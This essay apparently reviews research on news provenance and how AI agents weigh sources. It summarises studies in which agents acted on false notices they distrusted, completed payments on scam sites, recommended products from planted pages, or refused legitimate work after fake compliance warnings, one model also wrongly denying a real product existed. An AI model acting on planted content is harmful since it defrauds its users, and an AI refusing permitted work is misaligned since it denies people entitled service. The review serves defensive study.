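### News that no issuer will sign

Better tools won't produce a signature for every true report, because sometimes the only party that could sign has decided to keep quiet.

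In late February 2026, Axios reported, based on two unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Axios described the inquiry as a first step towards designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a penalty usually reserved for companies from adversarial countries. About a week later, on 5 March, the Pentagon announced that it had made that designation, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

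A purchasing agent at a defence contractor could have used the leak when it was about to renew a year's subscription to Claude. Under a rule that accepts only issuer-signed information, it would have ignored the report until the Pentagon made a statement. Axios could have signed its article to show that it stood behind the reporting, but its two sources couldn't have signed anything without revealing their identities, so the agent would have had to rely on Axios's record.

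The agent would also have had to read the story carefully, because Axios reported an inquiry that might lead to a penalty. An agent that concluded the penalty had already been imposed would have been wrong for a week, or permanently if the Pentagon had changed its mind.

Early reports are unsigned simply because official statements take time. Neighbours may see police cars outside the chief executive's house hours before the police press office issues a statement. A signed statement will probably follow, but the share price will have moved by then.

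Accusations of wrongdoing are the hardest case. The accused company can leave the accusation unsigned and sign a denial, making the denial the only evidence that an agent following the rule could accept. The denial is very weak evidence, because a guilty company would issue the same one as an innocent company. Denials can still be correct, as the White House's was on 7 April 2025.

The worked example assumed that issuers sign the same share of every kind of announcement. They would probably sign announcements of dividends and new products promptly, and bad news late or never. When nobody signs a kind of news, such as an accusation against a company, a missing signature provides no information, and the agent's estimate stays at the share of such reports that are false. When the law requires a company to publish a statement on its website, like the one in the false Vinci release, its absence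 from the site is strong evidence of a forgery. An agent that applied one average signing rate to both would distrust the accusation too much and the forged company statement too little.

### People who can't sign, and people who shouldn't

Some publishers lack credentials because they can't afford them or have never heard of them. A local newspaper may be the first to report a factory fire, but it is less likely than an international agency to have a certificate and newsroom software that supports signing. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* observes that the absence of C2PA data can lead a system to trust content less, even though the standard is voluntary.

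Small and local sources already have trouble reaching AI systems. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, chatbots answered 79% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. They understood Hindi well enough, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A signature requirement would probably add to this disadvantage unless Hindi newsrooms adopted signing as quickly as English-language ones.

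For other people, signing is dangerous. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a WITNESS report on the privacy risks of C2PA. In one of the report's scenarios, a documentary maker uses editing software that supports Content Credentials. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but her name is attached to the file.

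In this hypothetical scenario, the software works as designed, without a bug or an attack, and the signature makes it hard for her to deny that the clip is hers.

Leaving out her name might not protect her. WITNESS warns that someone could combine the times, places and device details from months of published work to reconstruct a photographer's movements, even if no single file revealed much. It also warns that a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry credentials. The C2PA standard would not have to change for this, because it already allows publishers to make identity statements compulsory, which some have legitimate reasons to do.

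In its own assessment of possible harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, C2PA accepts that its tools "may result in human rights violations" and that states might abuse the system. The standard calls for creators to opt in and lets people remove some sensitive details from a manifest. But some kinds of statement can't be removed, and C2PA concedes that removed information may still be accessible in some cases. Companies that build C2PA into their products can also ignore the guidance on privacy.

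Masnick notes that WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI and helped with the European code of practice on marking AI content. It objects to provenance systems that tie a file to a person when tying it to a device or an organisation would be enough. Apple's Reference Image, which can revoke a fraudulent picture without naming the photographer, is closer to what WITNESS wants. A newsroom could also check an anonymous clip, remove the source's details and publish the result under its own signature. The agent would then know which newsroom to hold responsible, but would have to trust that newsroom's checks.

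Agents that demand signatures would affect these people without ever dealing with them. If enough money and attention went to signed material, a photographer would have to choose between identifying herself and reaching fewer readers. The owner who set the rule would bear none of that harm and might never learn of it.

Checking also puts privacy at risk, as WITNESS points out. A certificate authority that receives an agent's revocation queries may be able to work out which news the owner is about to trade on.

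### When waiting is cheap

Defenders of the strict rule can fairly reply that an agent doesn't have to reject unsigned news forever. It can wait to act until a signature or an official statement arrives, so the only harm is what the delay causes.

Suppose, in the worked example, that waiting a day exposes every forgery and preserves 60% of the gain from a genuine announcement. Acting at once then gains only 0.4 units more than waiting if the announcement is genuine, and still loses 50 if it is forged. The break-even probability of forgery falls from 1.96% to 0.4/50.4, or about 0.79%. With 10 forgeries and 5% signing, the chance of a forgery is 1.05%, so the agent should wait after all. Acting at once would be better only if the delay destroyed more than about 53% of the gain.

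Many real decisions are of this kind. The contractor's purchasing agent could have put off renewing its Claude subscription for a week at little or no cost. A supplier's new bank details can wait until someone has phoned the supplier, provided the invoice isn't due that afternoon. Someone saving for retirement rarely needs to trade within the hour.

An agent that waits for confirmation loses a lot when the information's value decays quickly. The share price has usually absorbed a takeover bid by the time an official source confirms it, so a trading agent that always waits loses most of the benefit of reading the news. Donations after a disaster also lose value with delay.

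An agent also loses money by waiting for confirmation that will never come. If it waits for a company to sign a report of the company's own fraud, it will hold the shares until a court or a regulator steps in. The wait for a second independent report might be shorter.

The calculation changes again if ignoring a report is more dangerous than acting on it. Suppose an agent was due to pay for its owner's flight to Caracas on the morning of 3 January 2026. Unsigned reports of an American attack were reason enough to postpone the payment, at the risk of a higher fare. An agent that ignored them until a government signed a statement would have bought the ticket. A provenance rule therefore has to specify whether waiting means holding a scheduled action or letting it proceed. Holding a scheduled payment is usually the cautious choice, even if the warning comes from a stranger. But a stranger who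 learns this could use false alarms to delay a rival's payments, so the agent would still need a limit on how long an unsigned warning can hold up a payment.

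## Do agents weigh sources well, and how can this be tested?

Checking where a report came from protects an agent's owner only if the result changes what the agent does. Researchers have tested this by changing the source attached to a claim, asking models what they believe before giving them tools, and sending agents to fraudulent websites. Models in these tests often recognised that something was untrustworthy and acted on it anyway.

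### Changing only the stated source

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action. For example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The agent can see a trusted directory entry, an out-of-date memory and an outside note that names other recipients. It also has a written policy under which it may base such a choice on current requests and trusted records, but not on outside notes or old records.

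The researchers then added one statement to each task, labeled as trusted and current in one version and as untrusted and external in the other. The two versions were otherwise identical, so a difference in the agent's choice could be attributed to the label. Some statements supported the correct action and others competed with it.

Across five open-weight models, changing a statement's trust label changed the agent's choice in 1.7% of cases when the statement supported the correct action and 5.4% when it competed with that action. The effect for competing statements ranged from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 15% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Most of those changes were improvements. Relabelling a competing statement from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of choices and made 1.2% wrong.

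Untrusted statements still influenced decisions. The models chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases with no added statement, 9.5% with a competing statement marked untrusted, and 12.2% with one marked trusted. Marking the statement untrusted rather than trusted therefore prevented only about half of the added errors. Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in how strongly four of the models favoured the correct answer, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of each piece of text in the answer divided by the probability of anything else, summed over the answer). A competing statement lowered this score by 2.08 if marked trusted and by 1.10 if marked untrusted.

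The percentages are small partly because other trusted evidence in each task settled the answer. The portfolio agent has no such evidence when it reads about an overnight arrest. Liao and colleagues also tested something closer to its situation by removing one piece of valid evidence at a time. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right with all the evidence, wrong without the valid piece, and right again when the unauthorised material was also removed. In one case, a traveller had asked for two bags but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two with all the evidence, four when the current request was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well.

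The written policy cut errors caused by untrusted competing statements from 14.9% to 9.5% on average, and from 20.8% to 2.7% for Mistral-Small, though DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve. But it also cut errors caused by trusted competing statements, and the share of choices that depended on the label hardly changed, so the models did not become much better at telling sources apart.

Familiar source names can affect an agent's choices much more than a formal label. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on choices such as which product to buy or which hotel to book. The models picked an item from a source they favoured over one from a source they disfavoured about two-thirds of the time, even though the favoured item met one fewer of the user's requirements. Relabelling an item with a preferred source was enough to raise its chances of being picked.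 *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also reports that source preferences sometimes override the content completely, and that simple prompts often fail to correct them.

Models have some reasonable preferences among sources. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models faced with conflicting claims tend to believe governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But the models apply this ranking to whatever name appears in the text, and an impostor can type that name as easily as the real source can.

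Models can also be more likely to reject a true claim when a source words it cautiously. In an older test that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presented the same claims in hedged and confident wording. The models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident. Their error rate on false claims was nearly the same either way.

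### Notices that models distrust and act on

A model's rating of a source's credibility is a poor guide to how the model will act. For *Beyond Belief* (2026), Kanaan, Lee and colleagues wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for passwords or payments, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed time or place. The model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars.

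The researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as distrust. They counted an action as harmful only if the model made a complete tool call that included the false content.

| Model | False notices acted on despite distrust | All false notices, no rating asked | All false notices, rating asked | All false notices, rating and warning | Genuine notices, rating asked | Genuine notices, rating and warning |
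|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67% | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27% | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Asking for the rating was a mild defence, since harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average without it. Nobody asks for a rating in ordinary use, so a test that asks for one first will make an agent look safer than it is.

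The kind of action mattered more than the credibility rating. Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of the false logistics notices, even though it gave those an average credibility of only 1.7. This may be reasonable, since a wrong calendar entry usually does less harm than a wrong payment. Kanaan and colleagues also note that models lacked the information to check some of the logistics claims.

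The models were also obeying their users. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and the rate for distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. But actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. The researchers did not record whether a model that carried out a harmful request also warned the user about it, which would matter a lot in practice.

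Adding typical signs of a scam to the false notices lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

A short warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. For Gemini, it cut them from 29% to 7%, but it also cut actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%. With equal numbers of true and false notices, the warning would block nearly two genuine actions for every harmful one it prevented. The ratio is worse in practice because most notices are genuine. In the earlier example of 1,000 announcements with 10 forgeries, the same rates would prevent about two harmful actions and block about 406 genuine ones. If acting on a forgery loses 50 units and acting on a genuine notice gains 1, the warning would save 110 units and lose 406. It would have a net benefit only if more than about 3.6% of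 the announcements were forged.

Training gave better results on some measures. The researchers trained two of the models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct actions, then tested them on 204 real attacks taken from fact-checks and scam text messages. With the rating question included, Llama's harmful actions fell from 78% to 27%, with almost no loss on genuine requests. Gemma 2 9B's harmful actions fell from 87% to 16%, but the share of genuine requests it acted on also fell, from 98% to 84%. Without the rating question, the trained Llama still acted on 71% of attacks. A control version trained only on genuine notices acted on nearly all the attacks, which suggests that teaching an agent to complete tasks without showing it fakes can make it easier to deceive.

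### Newer models with the same gap

Most of the models in that study are small or old, but later ones show a similar gap. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on ordinary tasks such as booking a rental. The tasks took place on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones. The models completed the harmful payment, login or other final step on 11% to 35% of the scam sites, and completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on the legitimate sites.

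The researchers then asked the same models whether each site was a scam, instead of giving them a task to do there. The models recognised 88% to 100% of the scams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified 98% when asked, although 35% had deceived it while it was working. In some runs, the agent had noted the suspicious terms but treated the user's request as permission to accept them.

Every scam site in this test showed a clue that it was a scam before the final step. One rental site stated that the $150 deposit would not count towards the rent. The results therefore concern lies that an attentive reader could catch, whereas a false report of an arrest might contain no such clue. Adding a one-sentence warning made the agents harder to deceive but also less likely to complete the legitimate tasks.

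Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, found the gap even when nobody was lying. In one of their tasks, an agent must book a spa session. One screen shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another lists the hot tub at 40 °C. General-purpose models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, made harmful bookings of this kind in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's request mentioned the danger in one sentence, the range was 1.1% to 22.0%.

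The same sentence stopped agents far less often when they read it on a screen. This is also source weighting, which helps because a model that gives priority to its user's words is harder to hijack with hidden commands. But an agent may then give too little weight to a genuine warning it finds on the web.

Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs. The researchers ran some of these models at more than one level of reasoning effort, for five configurations in total. Three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort had the lowest harm rate, 0.2%, largely because it ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful tasks, so the harm rate alone is a misleading way to compare configurations. At low effort, the same model was more useful, completing 83.6% of harmless tasks with a harm rate of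 3.6%.

### Search agents that endorse planted pages

An agent can also pass a falsehood on to its owner as a recommendation. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with different kinds of planted material, making 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

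The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden instructions worked in 0.3% of cases on average. A page posing as an authority worked in 14%, several apparently independent pages in 25%, and a page posing as an authority and cited by other pages in 37%. Wang and Saxena likewise found that false evidence worked far better than false instructions on their trading agent.

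Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 39% of cases with one planted source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating the same page up to three times made almost no difference. The model therefore had some protection against simple copying but none against an attacker who invents several publishers. Jiao and colleagues found a related weakness in models that treated pages with a common origin as independent evidence.

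General advice to examine sources helped some models more than others. It cut the success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

A follow-up showed that the two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, were resistant in very different ways. The researchers asked both to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, in ten situations. With clean search results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it wrongly denied that OpenClaw or a way to add the required skill existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When three planted pages recommended an invented add-on, Claude still refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten cases.

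Ten situations is a small sample, but the main test had put these models less than one percentage point apart. Claude's refusals also seem to depend on the stakes. When the researchers rewrote four situations so that the add-on would only read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped denying that the product existed, though it still usually failed to give a useful answer.

These results also don't show how a model will perform on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted page in the main search test, but unlabelled fake headlines changed 46% of its decisions in Wang and Saxena's trading test.

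### Warnings that are false

An attacker can use false warnings to stop a cautious agent from doing legitimate work. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed fabricated compliance notices in documents that agents read during 51 office tasks, then counted how often models failed tasks they could complete without the notice.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that puts caution first |
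|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini completed 96% of the normal tasks under both prompts, so a developer who checked for false rejection only on those tasks would have concluded that the cautious prompt had no downside.

Provenance labels helped agents complete document tasks despite a false warning. In 15 such tasks, Xiao labelled how far each source could be trusted and told the agents to check any warning against official records or the underlying document before stopping. Completion rose from 13% with the cautious prompt to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Falsifying the labels had little effect in these tasks because the agents could still consult the approval records.

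The improvement was smaller in a set of publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved from 31% to 38%. Still, these results are some of the best evidence that information about sources can make an agent more useful as well as safer. The labels were accurate because the researcher had supplied them, and the test included no way to authenticate a source.

### Attack success at a fixed rate of false rejection

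A model that refuses everything would score well on a test like Schlichtkrull's, which has no genuine documents. Wang and Saxena propose a scoring rule for trading agents that avoids this problem. It measures how often attacks succeed despite a defence and how often the defence interferes with genuine information, and it compares defences at the same rate of false rejection.

Most defences have an adjustable threshold. For example, a filter might give each report a trust score and block anything below 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would block more fakes but also more real news. Wang and Saxena want researchers to plot this trade-off across the full range of thresholds, because it is hard to judge a defence from its results at just one.

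For example, suppose filter A lets 10% of attacks succeed and rejects 20% of genuine news, while filter B lets 25% of attacks succeed and rejects 2% of genuine news. A stops more attacks, but only because it blocks more of everything. If A were loosened until it also rejected 2% of genuine news, and 40% of attacks then succeeded, B would be the better filter at that setting.

The right setting still depends on the owner's circumstances. With the earlier figures of 10 forgeries per 1,000 announcements, a loss of 50 for each forgery accepted and a gain of 1 for each genuine item accepted, A at its original setting loses about 248 units (50 from forgeries and 198 from missed news), while B loses about 145. With 100 forgeries per 1,000, A loses 680 and B loses 1,268, so the stricter filter, A, is better. An owner could use a published curve to work out which setting to choose.

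Wang and Saxena offer two baselines for judging future defences. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against their undefended agent and about 10% of the time against the aggregator with three analysts, and both had a false-rejection rate of about zero. They write that a filter would be a material improvement on the aggregator if it halved attack success while rejecting no more than 5% of real news. That is correct only if the filter halves the aggregator's rate. Halving the undefended agent's rate would leave it at about 31%, which is higher than the aggregator's, and the filter could also reject more real news.

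Wang and Saxena ask researchers to measure false rejection on realistic news, but their own figure for the aggregator comes from feeds without genuine shocks. Xiao's results also show that an attacker can raise the false rejection rate above any measured on undisturbed news.

### Planted items that carry a label

The way researchers present a fake can also determine the result. For example, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fooled rose from 0% to 46% when Wang and Saxena removed their fakes' adversarial marker, which an attacker would not add, and moved the fakes to the top of the feed. They conclude that marking planted items can make the models that a cautious owner would choose look much safer than they are.

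The marked condition, in which the agent received an accurate warning about the right item, is still informative because it resembles a provenance check that never fails. Claude apparently took full account of the warning, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini still changed their decisions in roughly two-thirds of trials. If a model ignores a correct warning beside the text, giving it the result of a signature check may not help much either.

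Like the marker, Kanaan and colleagues' rating question distorts a test by drawing the model's attention to whether the content is trustworthy. An agent doing its normal work has to think of that by itself.

### Tests with real signatures

None of these experiments shows how agents respond to real credentials. Liao and colleagues state that their label is a stand-in and "not an operational provenance channel". A model that reads "untrusted" in its prompt does not have to validate a file, interpret an expired certificate or decide what a missing manifest means. The label is also always right, while a real check can fail, as the cases of Nikon's camera and the altered timestamps showed.

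Email would be an obvious place to test authentication, because many messages already carry a DKIM signature. But *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark of fraudulent emails, gives agents the sender, subject, body and links without the result of a signature check.

The closest test with working cryptography covers messages between agents with the same owner. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one agent turn a user's request into a list of requirements for other agents. Software authenticated the list, checked it on arrival and compared the final decision with the list. In the main runs, the signing and checking software shared a single secret key. Replaying the recorded lists with true digital signatures produced the same verdicts.

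With Qwen3-8B, the signed lists cut unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. Changing a signed list on its way to the other agents never led to an unsafe decision. But an attacker who could influence the first agent before signing was much more successful, because the software then correctly signed a list that was already wrong. One misleading line raised unsafe decisions from 15% to 38% for Qwen3-8B, from 11% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 17% to 97% for Gemma 4 12B.

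In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' study, a further check blocked all of these early attacks but also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. In their system, software rather than the model verifies the signature and can stop the decision, which is probably how a trading agent should use signatures too. The study therefore doesn't show how a model would weigh a signed news report against an unsigned one.

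Louck and colleagues' software-package test comes closer to answering that question, but it covered only valid signatures on claims the signer had no authority to make.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, proposes following a single file from its creation to a disputed decision, giving each reviewer only the evidence they would normally have. The test would measure the quality of the decision rather than whether the provenance data survived. No published study appears to have done this with an agent that makes trades or payments. It is unknown how such an agent would treat a photograph whose credentials are revoked, expired or missing. More than 99% of the news photographs in IPTC's November survey had no credentials.
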